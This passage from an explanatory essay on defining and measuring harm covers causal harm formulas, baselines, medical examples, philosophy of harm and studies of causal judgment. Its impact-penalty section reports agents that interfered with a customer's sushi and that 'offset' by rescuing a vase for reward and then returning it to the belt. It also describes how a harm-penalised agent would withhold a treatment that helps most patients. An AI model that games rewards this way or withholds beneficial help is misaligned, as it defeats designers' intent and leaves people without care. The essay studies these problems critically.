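- **H1:** $u(o) < d$, so the outcome is worse for the person than the default.
- **H2:** There are alternatives $x'$ and $o'$ such that $X = x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$.

It *strictly harms* the person if it also meets a third:

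- **H3:** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would have led to with nothing held fixed.

This definition counts Batman's heart attack as a harm because it caused his death, and being dead is worse than the default of being alive. The heart attack is a cause because Batman lives if you remove it while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Robin's missing golf clubs fail H1, provided that he had no reason to expect any.

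H3 matters when an act prevents something worse. Richens and colleagues describe a case in which Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. If you remove the shot but hold fixed that Eve did not torture him, Bob lives, so the shot meets H1 and H2. But without the shot Eve would have tortured him to death, which is worse than a painless death, so the shot fails H3 and counts as harm but not strict harm.

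Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add a measure of how much harm an event does. For each contrast that satisfies the causal condition, they compute

$$\max\{0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\}$$

and take the largest result. They apply this to the two treatments with recovery as the default utility. Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of people whom the disease would otherwise have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because four-fifths of the 20 per cent who die after it would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues, who compare each treatment only with no treatment, had 10 per cent and zero.

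The two definitions also give different results for patients who have taken the test. Giving treatment 2 only to those who need it still kills one in ten of them. Under the causal definition, the treatment harms all the patients it kills, even though the disease would have killed them anyway, as the cannonball would have killed Batman. Under both definitions, the test lowers the harm figure for treatment 2 by 0.1, because it spares the robust patients with the allergy.

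### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that the formula can never count a default action as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient. But if the standard drug is the default, the formula compares the drug with itself and returns zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that anyone asking whether the drug did harm should compare it with no drug. This answers the example, but it leaves the choice of comparison to whoever uses the formula.

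A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the formula would favour doing nothing over treatment 2, even though treatment 2 raises the recovery rate from 50 to 80 per cent. An agent with a harm-penalised utility scores treatment 2 at $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment at 0.5, so it withholds treatment once $\lambda$ is above 3. In the aripiprazole study, Richens and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 10 and 100 and described large values as appropriate for medicine. At those settings, an agent with only treatment 2 available would withhold it, and half its patients would die.

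The two groups also disagree about preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, Alice does not harm Bob, so they offer a *path-specific* version, which ignores the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve does. In this version, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had not stolen them, so she harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller chooses which paths to ignore, and can therefore choose them to get a particular verdict.

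Richens and colleagues think that some such choice is unavoidable. In one of their cases, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. The causal model is the same as for the merciful shooting, but people tend to say that the theft harmed Bob and the shooting didn't. A formula that depends only on the causal model and the utilities must treat the two alike. If the defaults match, H3 classes both acts as harm but not strict harm. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" can be a question about the act's direct effect or its total effect, with a different answer for each.

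Their best counterexample to the causal definition involves a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to save him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If you hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. Holding facts fixed gives the right verdict on Batman, but here it wrongly implies that the officer harmed the soldier by staying put, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't prevent this verdict, because a rescue attempt would have led to an equally bad outcome, not a worse one.

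Richens and colleagues also reject the figure of 16 per cent for treatment 1, because doctors usually call a drug less effective, not harmful, when it does nothing for a patient whom another drug would have saved. They add that checking every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed is intractable in large models. Beckers and colleagues accept the complexity result but expect most models of real disputes to have only a few variables.

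### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a paper of December 2025, raise a different problem. They imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
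| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (rank 6) |

Suppose a hospital switches from its current standard to a new treatment whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half the patients, however the outcomes are correlated. Weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half, but no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A hospital that starts with no treatment would switch to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. If the outcomes' ranks serve as utilities, all three options have the same expected utility, 3.5.

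The circle arises because the rule counts patients without weighing how much each one gains or loses. Saving a sixth of patients from death counts the same as sparing a sixth of them side effects. With only two possible outcomes, such as recovery and death, every gain is the same size and the circle cannot occur. The result therefore applies to rules that count people, compare options in pairs, and allow three or more levels of outcome.

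The problem of circular choices does not apply to the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues. With a fixed default, each option gets a single score, so choices based on those scores cannot go in a circle. Even if the hospital makes each new treatment its default, it switches only when the expected benefit is at least $1 + \lambda$ times the expected harm. Benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, so no switch can lower expected utility, and a circle is possible only among exact ties. In the tuberculosis case with $\lambda$ above zero, the hospital never switches, because the benefit only equals the harm in each comparison. It keeps whichever of the three options it had first, so the formula's recommendation depends entirely on the default.

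Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it has lower expected utility than the current standard. This rules out circular rankings, but it no longer distinguishes the two treatments in the earlier example, which have equal expected utility. The results also depend heavily on the utilities chosen. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities with the same order of outcomes, from death up to a full cure, and switching from one set to the other reverses the ranking of the three options.

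### Why a perfect trial does not measure individual harm

A randomised trial gives each patient one option. It can show what share of patients recover with and without a treatment, but not whether the same patient would have recovered in both cases. As Sawant and Stensrud put it, the trial identifies the distribution of outcomes under each option but not their joint distribution, which the probability of harm depends on.

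The two treatments for the deadly disease illustrate how much this leaves open. A perfect trial of either one would report that 50 per cent recover untreated and 80 per cent recover treated. Let $Y_0$ and $Y_a$ be a patient's outcomes without and with treatment, where 1 is recovery. The trial restricts the harm only to a range:

$$\max\{0,\; P(Y_0{=}1) - P(Y_a{=}1)\} \;\le\; P(Y_0{=}1,\, Y_a{=}0) \;\le\; \min\{P(Y_0{=}1),\, P(Y_a{=}0)\}$$

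For both treatments, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Treatment 2 harms nobody if everyone with the allergy would have died anyway, and one patient in five if they would all have recovered. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the example's assumptions about how the treatments work, and enrolling more patients would not reveal them. The aripiprazole result relies on a similar assumption, that each patient's random variation stays the same from one dose to another.

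Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model could use the top of the range as a cautious estimate. That would guarantee the intended degree of harm aversion, but the agent would score both treatments at 0.2 and couldn't tell them apart.

Some statisticians conclude that doctors should not base decisions on individual harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in which Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating patients whenever treatment improves the average outcome, while Mueller and Pearl want to give harm more weight than benefit.

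Testing patients for robustness can establish the exact amount of harm, which a larger trial cannot. If researchers run the trial separately in each group, they find that all the untreated robust patients recover, so every death among treated robust patients is a harm. All the other untreated patients die, so no death among treated patients in that group is a harm. The harm of giving treatment 2 to everyone is then $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Most real measurements predict less perfectly, and Sawant and Stensrud warn that they may only narrow the range of possible values. A better model of the patients can therefore make individual harm measurable, but only to the extent that facts about a patient before treatment determine what would happen without treatment.

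### Estimating harm from behaviour and from data

The same gap limits what people can learn about an AI system by watching it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a system that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment. It shows that observers can infer only a range for how much harm the system believes its decisions cause. A medical system that knows both recovery rates for treatment 2 might believe that the treatment harms nobody or that it harms a fifth of patients. (The inequality printed in the paper would give a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for this example, apparently because it uses the recovery rate under treatment where it should use the death rate.) Observers can infer even less about a counterfactual measure of fairness, since any behaviour is consistent with the system believing that its decisions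 are perfectly fair. Bellot and colleagues take such results as a reason to study and design the world models of AI systems instead of relying on observed behaviour.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a harm penalty to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy that maximises its total reward over many steps. They subtract a penalty from the outcome of each action. The penalty is proportional to the *harm rate*, the probability that the action leaves the person worse off than a chosen reference action would have. The correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions cannot be estimated from data, so they assume one and repeat the analysis with others.

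They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. An agent trained only on outcomes had an average outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With an assumed correlation of zero and a penalty weight of 5, the harm rate fell by about 70 per cent, to 0.081, but the outcome score also fell by about 16 per cent, to 5.11. With assumed correlations of 0.5 and 1, the harm rate was about 0.11.

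These figures are less robust than they look. The formula that Li and colleagues use makes the harm rate depend on the assumed correlation, yet they report the same 0.268 for the ordinary agent under all three assumptions. They seem to have varied the correlation when training the agents but not when scoring them. If so, the experiment does not show how much the measured harm would change with the correlation. The fixed reference action prevents a circle like the one in the tuberculosis example, but the penalty counts only how many patients are harmed, so an action that leaves a patient slightly worse off incurs the same penalty as one that leaves the patient gravely ill.

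## What is harm measured against, and who chooses?

Richens and colleagues' formula requires a default action to calculate harm, and Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a default utility. The causal model supplies neither. Beckers and colleagues show this with two cases that have the same equations and can have the same utilities, but get opposite verdicts on harm.

Suppose Batman keeps golf clubs he could have given Robin, and in a second case considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. Let $G$ be 1 if Batman hands over the clubs or the tip and 0 if he keeps them. In both cases, the other man's utility is 0.6 if $G = 1$ and 0.5 if $G = 0$, and Batman sets $G$ to 0. He harms the other man if this leaves him below a default utility $d$. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so $d$ is 0.5 and Batman does not harm him. An American waiter depends on tips and almost always gets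 one, so $d$ is 0.6 and Batman harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, $d$ is 0.5 and there is no harm.

The verdict on Robin can change too. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy Robin new clubs before every season, then keeping the clubs this year does harm Robin. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing $d$, and they consider this an advantage. If two people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising him, the definition traces their disagreement to the choice of default but doesn't settle who is right.

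### A car with two options or three

People can also disagree about harm because they consider different options. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car in its lane that it would hit within eight seconds. Its maker's standard gives a driver ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and the crash injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt.

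Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, with 1 as the default. Steering into the fence then counts as harm. Bob and the car's maker disagree about *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. The maker includes two options in the model, steering into the fence and doing nothing. Doing nothing would have been worse, so under that model there is no strict harm. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, which he thinks would have left him unhurt. Under his model, the car strictly harmed him.

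A better model could settle part of this by letting engineers work out whether a driver with Bob's reflexes would have made the swerve. But even if he would have, the maker can still reply that the car had only the two options its designers gave it, and Bob can answer that he is complaining about that design.

In another of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans because it is more accurate overall than doctors. The system misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. Her family and the hospital may agree about what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The family compares her death with that outcome, but the hospital says that using the system is the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under it.

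### One patient, five baselines

Suppose Ana has a progressive illness and is at 70 on a scale where 100 is full health. Without treatment, she would fall to 30 in a year. Her doctor gives her an old drug, and she ends the year at 50. Most hospitals have switched to a newer drug that would have left her at 60, but her insurance entitles her only to the old one. Her doctor could also have enrolled her in a trial of a third drug, which would have brought her to 80. Did the doctor harm her?

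| Baseline | Ana's health on that baseline | Verdict on the old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 30 | Benefit of 20 |
| Her previous state | 70 | Harm of 20 |
| Standard practice | 60 | Harm of 10 |
| What she was entitled to | 50 | Neither |
| The best available option | 80 | Harm of 30 |

Medical research could correct any number in the middle column. It could not tell anyone which row to use.

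Philosophers have tried to narrow the choice by finding cases where a baseline gives the wrong answer. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, uses a patient much like Ana to argue against the previous-state baseline. The disease made her worse and the drug slowed it, so a good baseline should hold the disease constant. Zhou avoids this problem by counting a decline as harm only if the event caused it. Immerman replies with a case in which a man pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. The push made you worse off than you were a moment before, but it helped you overall. Zhou's account concerns harm in some respect, so it can accept that the push harmed your knee, but anyone deciding whether to push still has to compare a skinned knee with being hit by a car.

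Measuring harm against what the victim was entitled to handles neglect better. If a man starves his dog, and would otherwise have beaten it, we can still say he harmed it, because he owed it food. Immerman considers a baseline of this kind, on which you harm someone if you leave them worse off than they would have been had you met your obligations and done no more. He objects that obligations sometimes require harm. If a parent can stop a dog from attacking a toddler only by throwing a rock at the dog, the parent ought to throw it, but the rock still harms the dog.

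If harm is measured against the best available option, some generous acts count as harmful. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, points out that you would harm a stranger by giving her $1,000 when you could have given her $2,000. He also finds the baseline arbitrary, since one could equally well say that only the worst option harms and all the others benefit.

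Immerman prefers to measure harm against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline is neutral and presupposes no view about duties. He accepts its implication that starving the dog is not a harm. He thinks neglect can be very wrong without being harm, much as letting your niece drown is terrible but drowning her would be worse. That is a defensible use of the word, but it makes "avoid harm" a poor instruction for a system that looks after people, because a nursing robot could stop bringing meals and still comply.

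### Machines that penalise their own side effects

Computer scientists met the same choice when they tried to stop agents from causing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that subtract an impact penalty from their reward. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

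where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The relative reachability measure, for example, asks how many states the agent can no longer get to that it could have reached from the baseline. This is a measure of change and not of anyone's well-being, but it needs a baseline just as harm does.

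If the baseline is the starting state, the agent interferes with other people. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state cannot be restored, so agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best performance. Using this baseline means blaming the agent for changes it did not cause, which is the same mistake as blaming Ana's doctor for her disease.

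Measuring harm against what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, but it can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own useful effects to avoid a penalty. In the researchers' example, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

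The *stepwise inaction* baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so it has no reason to undo a rescue later. In its simple form, this baseline misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it does nothing throughout. Agents with this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

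The inaction baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but admit that this is hard to define independently of the task. It also relies on a standard of competent driving, which using inaction as the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

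Even "doing nothing" has more than one meaning. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but idle, while earlier work they cite uses a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. The two differ in the case of the hospital's scan reader. If it had been idle that day, perhaps nobody would have read the patient's scan, but if the hospital had never installed it, a doctor would have read the scan and probably found the tumour.

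Later work has moved the choice around without removing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for the reasons Krakovna and colleagues gave. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method that measures how much an action $a$ changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals:

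$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

Here $Q_i$ is the value the agent could achieve for goal $i$, and $a_0$ is a baseline action that the designer specifies. Li and colleagues let the reference action for their harm rate come from an existing policy, which amounts to using current practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a scheme for insuring AI agents in which the contract identifies the "no-op", the action that counts as doing nothing. The insurer and the customer then choose the baseline, and people outside the contract have no say.

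*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly looked for such side effects when evaluating agents built on language models, not when training them. If so, whoever writes the evaluation decides what counts as damage.

### Doing without harm

Some philosophers conclude from this that the concept isn't worth saving. Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes to replace it with less problematic notions. Alastair Norcross keeps the word but denies that there are any basic facts about which acts harm people. Eggleston (2025) explains in *Some Acts Really Harm* that Norcross thinks the basic facts are all comparative: an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. "She harmed him" then means that she left him worse off than the *appropriate* alternative would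 have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative that is.

Norcross illustrates this with an example in which his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. When people are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, it may be true to say that the will harmed him, but when they are discussing how he treated his father, it may be true to say that it benefited him.

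In the case of the waiter, the verdict depended on where Batman ate dinner, which is a fact about the act and its surroundings. For Norcross, it can also depend on who is discussing the act afterwards. An AI system that applied his account correctly might tell the father's lawyer that the will was harmful and tell the rest of the family that it wasn't, even though its model of the world hadn't changed.

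Eggleston objects that if Norcross were right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act wasn't harmful." Everyone who speaks English knows that "here" refers to different places when different people use it, but hardly anyone thinks "harm" works that way. Eggleston doubts that competent speakers could be so wrong about the meaning of an ordinary word.

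He also defends the standard comparison with what would have happened without the act, provided that "without the act" means the agent was inactive or absent. Norcross objects with a case in which a scientist gives a visitor a hundred buttons. If the visitor presses none, a victim suffers agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, button 98 reduces it a little more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. The visitor presses 99. Norcross thinks she has obviously harmed the victim. Eggleston replies that she has given him a tiny benefit, and that choosing it shows she is a monster.

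To test the two views, Eggleston adds eleven buttons. One has the same effect as pressing nothing, and the other ten make the agony worse. It would be odd if these extra buttons turned pressing 99 from a harm into a benefit, and on his view they don't. An agent whose model of the world keeps improving will keep discovering new options. If it measures harm against inaction, a new option won't change its verdicts on the old ones, but if it measures against the best available option, a new option can reverse them, as seemed to happen on Thieme's account.

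But Eggleston defends both inaction and absence as baselines without choosing between them, and the scan reader example shows that they can give different answers. He also agrees with Norcross that comparing an act with what the agent would otherwise have done is hopeless, because it implies that Bobby Knight benefits the person he chokes. Eggleston's defence preserves definite facts about harm only once somebody has picked a baseline.

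Other replies to the sceptics avoid baselines. Johansson and Risberg deny that harm depends on context and think their simple analysis shows that Bradley's scepticism is ill-founded. An agent with an impact penalty would still need a value for $s'$.

### How much depends on calling something harm

The choice of baseline would matter less if little followed from calling something harm. In *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, Neil Feit accepts that cases like the golf clubs involve harm, which he calls *preventive* harm. He tries to explain away the intuition that Batman did nothing harmful, and argues that counting such cases as harm fits a range of plausible views about harm's moral significance. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) treats his account as the most elaborate attempt to give harm a more limited role in moral theory, and argues that it fails.

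Giving harm a limited role would move the difficulty to a second instruction for an AI system. If keeping your own golf clubs can harm a friend, a system told to avoid harm must also be told which harms to ignore. Whoever writes that second instruction will probably have to ask what the friend was entitled to expect.

Norcross's comparative facts raise a similar problem. Carlson, following Bradley, argues that if harm is always relative to an alternative, almost everything you do harms someone relative to one option and benefits them relative to another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming. Norcross can answer that an agent should simply compare the outcomes. But an agent that only compared outcomes could not choose between the two treatments with equal recovery rates, because it needs a baseline to prefer the less harmful one.

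### Could a better model supply the baseline?

It wouldn't be enough to measure harm against what would in fact have happened otherwise, even though this baseline seems to require no choice and a sufficiently good model might predict it. Carlson's best case against the standard account shows why. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. Board 1 pays $1,000, and a thin ring around it, which you can't hit on purpose, pays $1,200. Board 2 pays $100. If you hadn't hit board 1, you would have hit the ring by luck, whereas if you hadn't hit board 2, you would have won nothing. On that account, hitting board 1 would harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, so an agent that avoided harm on your behalf would take the $100 instead of the $1,000.

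The problem is that the baseline changes with the option being considered. If both boards were measured against the same sum of money, whatever its size, board 1 could not count as harmful while board 2 counted as beneficial. But a prediction of what would have happened after each throw does not provide a single sum, so somebody has to set one.

A model could also learn what people expect, what others have promised them and what is customary. These are facts, and knowing them would resolve many disputes about harm. A European tourist who leaves no tip in Chicago may change her mind about whether she harmed the waiter, without changing her concept of harm, once she learns how much of his income comes from tips.

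The facts can support more than one baseline, though. Suppose an employer promised a worker $12 an hour, has always paid him $8, and this week pays him $9, while similar firms pay $10. The employer benefited him relative to what he has come to expect, but harmed him relative to the promise or the custom. A system could know all four figures and the history behind them and still have to decide which baseline to use. Most people would choose the promise, which is a moral judgment about what an employer owes. If expectations always set the baseline, underpayment would no longer count as harm once it had gone on long enough for the worker to expect it.

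An AI system's success can also change the baseline. While most hospitals rely on doctors to read scans, standard practice supports the family of the patient with the missed tumour. Once every hospital has installed the scan reader, standard practice supports the hospital, though the facts of her death are the same. Designers could prevent this shift by fixing a baseline in writing, so that only new facts about the patient could change a verdict. They would still have to choose between the family's baseline and the hospital's, and two systems that differed only in that choice could share every fact about her case and never agree on whether she was harmed.

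## Why do people count some causes as doing the harm and pass over others?

People who agree on a baseline can still disagree about who or what did the harm, because every injury has many but-for causes (factors without which it would not have happened) and people usually name only one or two. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, imagine asking four experts about a serious traffic accident. The traffic engineer blames the design of the road, the educator blames poor driving lessons, the sociologist points to the pub where the driver got drunk, and the psychologist points to his recent breakup. All four may be right that the crash would not have happened without the factor they name.

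John Stuart Mill thought people had no philosophical right to single out causes like this. "The real cause, is the whole of these antecedents", he wrote. David Lewis, whose work shaped the modern counterfactual theory of causation, called the habit "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss its principles. On their view, oxygen is as much a cause of a forest fire as the arsonist's match. They may be right about causation, but their view creates a problem for the causal account of harm, which would then imply that oxygen harmed the owner of the cabin.

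### Two missing pens

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) studied the habit with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own but take them too. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). "Professor Smith caused the problem" received an average rating of 2.2, and the same statement about the assistant received −1.2, even though either pen would have been enough to take the message.

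Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, report a replication by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose that found a smaller gap between Smith and the assistant. On a scale from 1 to 7, Smith averaged 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. The midpoint is 4, so on average these participants barely agreed that Smith caused the problem. When the story allowed professors to take pens as well, Smith's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing with the same permission in both versions.

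*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) distinguishes *statistical* norms, which concern what usually happens, from *prescriptive* norms, which concern what is supposed to happen. Statistical norms explain why people rarely cite oxygen as the cause of a fire. They don't explain why people single out the professor in the pen case, because professors took pens all the time. Roxborough and Cumby tested a version in which the two kinds of norm conflict. Assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors weren't allowed to but always did. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

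The norm doesn't have to be moral. Hitchcock and Knobe described a battery that short-circuits if two wires touch it at the same time. People judged a wire to be more of a cause of the short circuit if it was not supposed to touch the battery.

### How one cause affects its partner

Icard and colleagues describe a story from earlier work in which Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. The coin lands heads and he rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin if he had needed more than 11, which is an unlikely roll, than if he had needed more than 2. This effect disappeared when either the coin or the dice would have been enough to win.

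Icard and colleagues explain such results by how people imagine alternatives. To judge whether $C$ caused an outcome, people sometimes imagine that $C$ did not happen and check whether the outcome disappears, which tests whether $C$ was necessary. At other times they imagine that $C$ did happen, let the other cause vary, and check whether the outcome follows, which tests whether $C$ was sufficient. The strength of $C$ as a cause is

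$$\kappa = P(C{=}0)\times\text{necessity} + P(C{=}1)\times\text{sufficiency}$$

Here $P$ measures how readily people imagine each possibility, and it is higher for normal ones. Each person's act was necessary for the problem, but sufficient only if the other person took a pen too. If people imagine a permitted act 90 per cent of the time and a forbidden one 10 per cent, the professor, who was forbidden to take a pen, scores $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, and the assistant, who was allowed to, scores $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If both have permission, each scores $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$, so the professor's score falls and the assistant's rises, as their ratings did in the replication.

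The formula also makes a stranger prediction for cases where either cause would have been enough. Neither cause was necessary and both were sufficient, so $\kappa$ is just $P(C{=}1)$, and someone who breaks a rule should seem *less* of a cause. To test this, Icard and colleagues wrote stories in which Suzy always behaves normally and Billy sometimes does not. In one story, a motion detector goes off if it detects two people. In another version, one person is enough. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules. After exclusions, the experiments had 426 and 370 participants, respectively.

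| What the outcome required | Type of norm | Norm broken | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | Prescriptive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Both causes | Statistical | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Either cause | Prescriptive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Either cause | Statistical | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The prediction held for both kinds of norm. If it also holds for killings, the case of two bullets striking a man at the same instant becomes even odder. If one gunman had legal authority to fire and the other was a murderer, people would be less willing to say that the murderer caused the death than if both had been authorised.

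People also don't seem to divide a fixed amount of causation among the causes. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) gave 1,000 people stories such as one in which Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book. When Sam stole a copy instead of borrowing it, or broke the equivalent rule in another story, Sam's rating as a cause rose by 2.30 points if Brook had behaved well and by 2.75 if Brook had behaved badly. If the total were fixed, Sam's misconduct would also lower Brook's rating more when Brook had behaved badly. By the study's figures, it lowered Brook's rating by only 0.43 points in that case, compared with 0.88 when Brook had behaved well.

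A second experiment, on 3,000 people, found the same pattern for wires and for an imaginary alien's organs. The analysis excluded another 2,060 people for failing an attention check or sharing an internet address, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people in general. But the results suggest that an AI system would not reproduce how people judge causes if it assigned the causes of an injury percentages that add up to 100.

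### An antidote without a poison

Halpern and Hitchcock build norms into a causal model with a *normality ordering*, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal. Their main reason is a puzzle in which an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard who does not know this adds an antidote, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. Most people say the antidote did not cause his survival, because there was no poison for it to counteract.

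Let $A$ be 1 if there is poison in the coffee, $B$ be 1 if there is antidote, and $S$ be 1 if the man survives:

$$S = \max(1 - A,\; B)$$

In the actual case, there is no poison ($A = 0$) and the antidote is given ($B = 1$). Under the definition of causation that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, you can change other variables, within limits, to see whether the outcome then depends on the suspected cause. Both the lightning and the match count as causes of the forest fire because, if you remove either one, the fire depends on the other. But if you set $A$ to 1 here, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause too. The equation has the same form as the one for the fire, with "no poison" and "antidote" in place of lightning and match, so any definition that uses only the equations must treat the two cases alike.

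The ordering adds the condition that the situation revealing the dependence, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the *witness*, must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Here the witness is coffee with poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock at first ranked coffee with neither substance 0, coffee with one of them 1, and coffee with both 2. They conclude that the antidote is not a cause. But under this ranking it still is, because the witness and the actual situation both have rank 1, and a tie satisfies the condition.

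Their later paper avoids this by allowing that some situations cannot be compared for normality. The witness contains poison, which makes it less normal than the actual situation, but it lacks an antidote, which makes it more normal. Neither situation is therefore at least as normal as the other, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The assassin's restraint stops counting too, because it has the same witness, but Halpern and Hitchcock do not find that especially counterintuitive.

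In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2018) asks whether we would feel differently in a world where poisoning was common or accepted. Ranking situations by how normal they are implies that we should. In that world, poisoned coffee without an antidote would be more normal than what happened, so the antidote would count as having saved a man whose coffee was never poisoned. It is hard to believe that other people's habits could determine whether the antidote saved him.

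The other solution is to add a variable, $N$, for whether the antidote neutralised any poison:

$$N = A \times B, \qquad S = \max(1 - A,\; N)$$

One of the limits on changing variables now rules out the antidote as a cause, however common poisoning is. For the antidote to count as a cause, the man must survive when you add poison to the coffee and keep the antidote in it, even if you hold the steps between antidote and survival at their actual values. $N$ was actually 0, and with poison in the coffee and $N$ at 0, he dies. Halpern calls this arguably the better solution, and a chemist could check it by testing the cup.

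Blanchard and Schaffer use this example and others to argue that an account of causation doesn't need norms. Halpern disagrees, partly because nobody has shown that extra variables can always replace norms. The pen example supports him, because a perfect recording of the desk would show two people each taking a pen, and no additional physical detail would make the professor's pen matter more. The normality ordering distinguishes them because it grades each cause by its most normal witness, and a morning on which the professor leaves the pens alone is more normal than one on which the assistant does.

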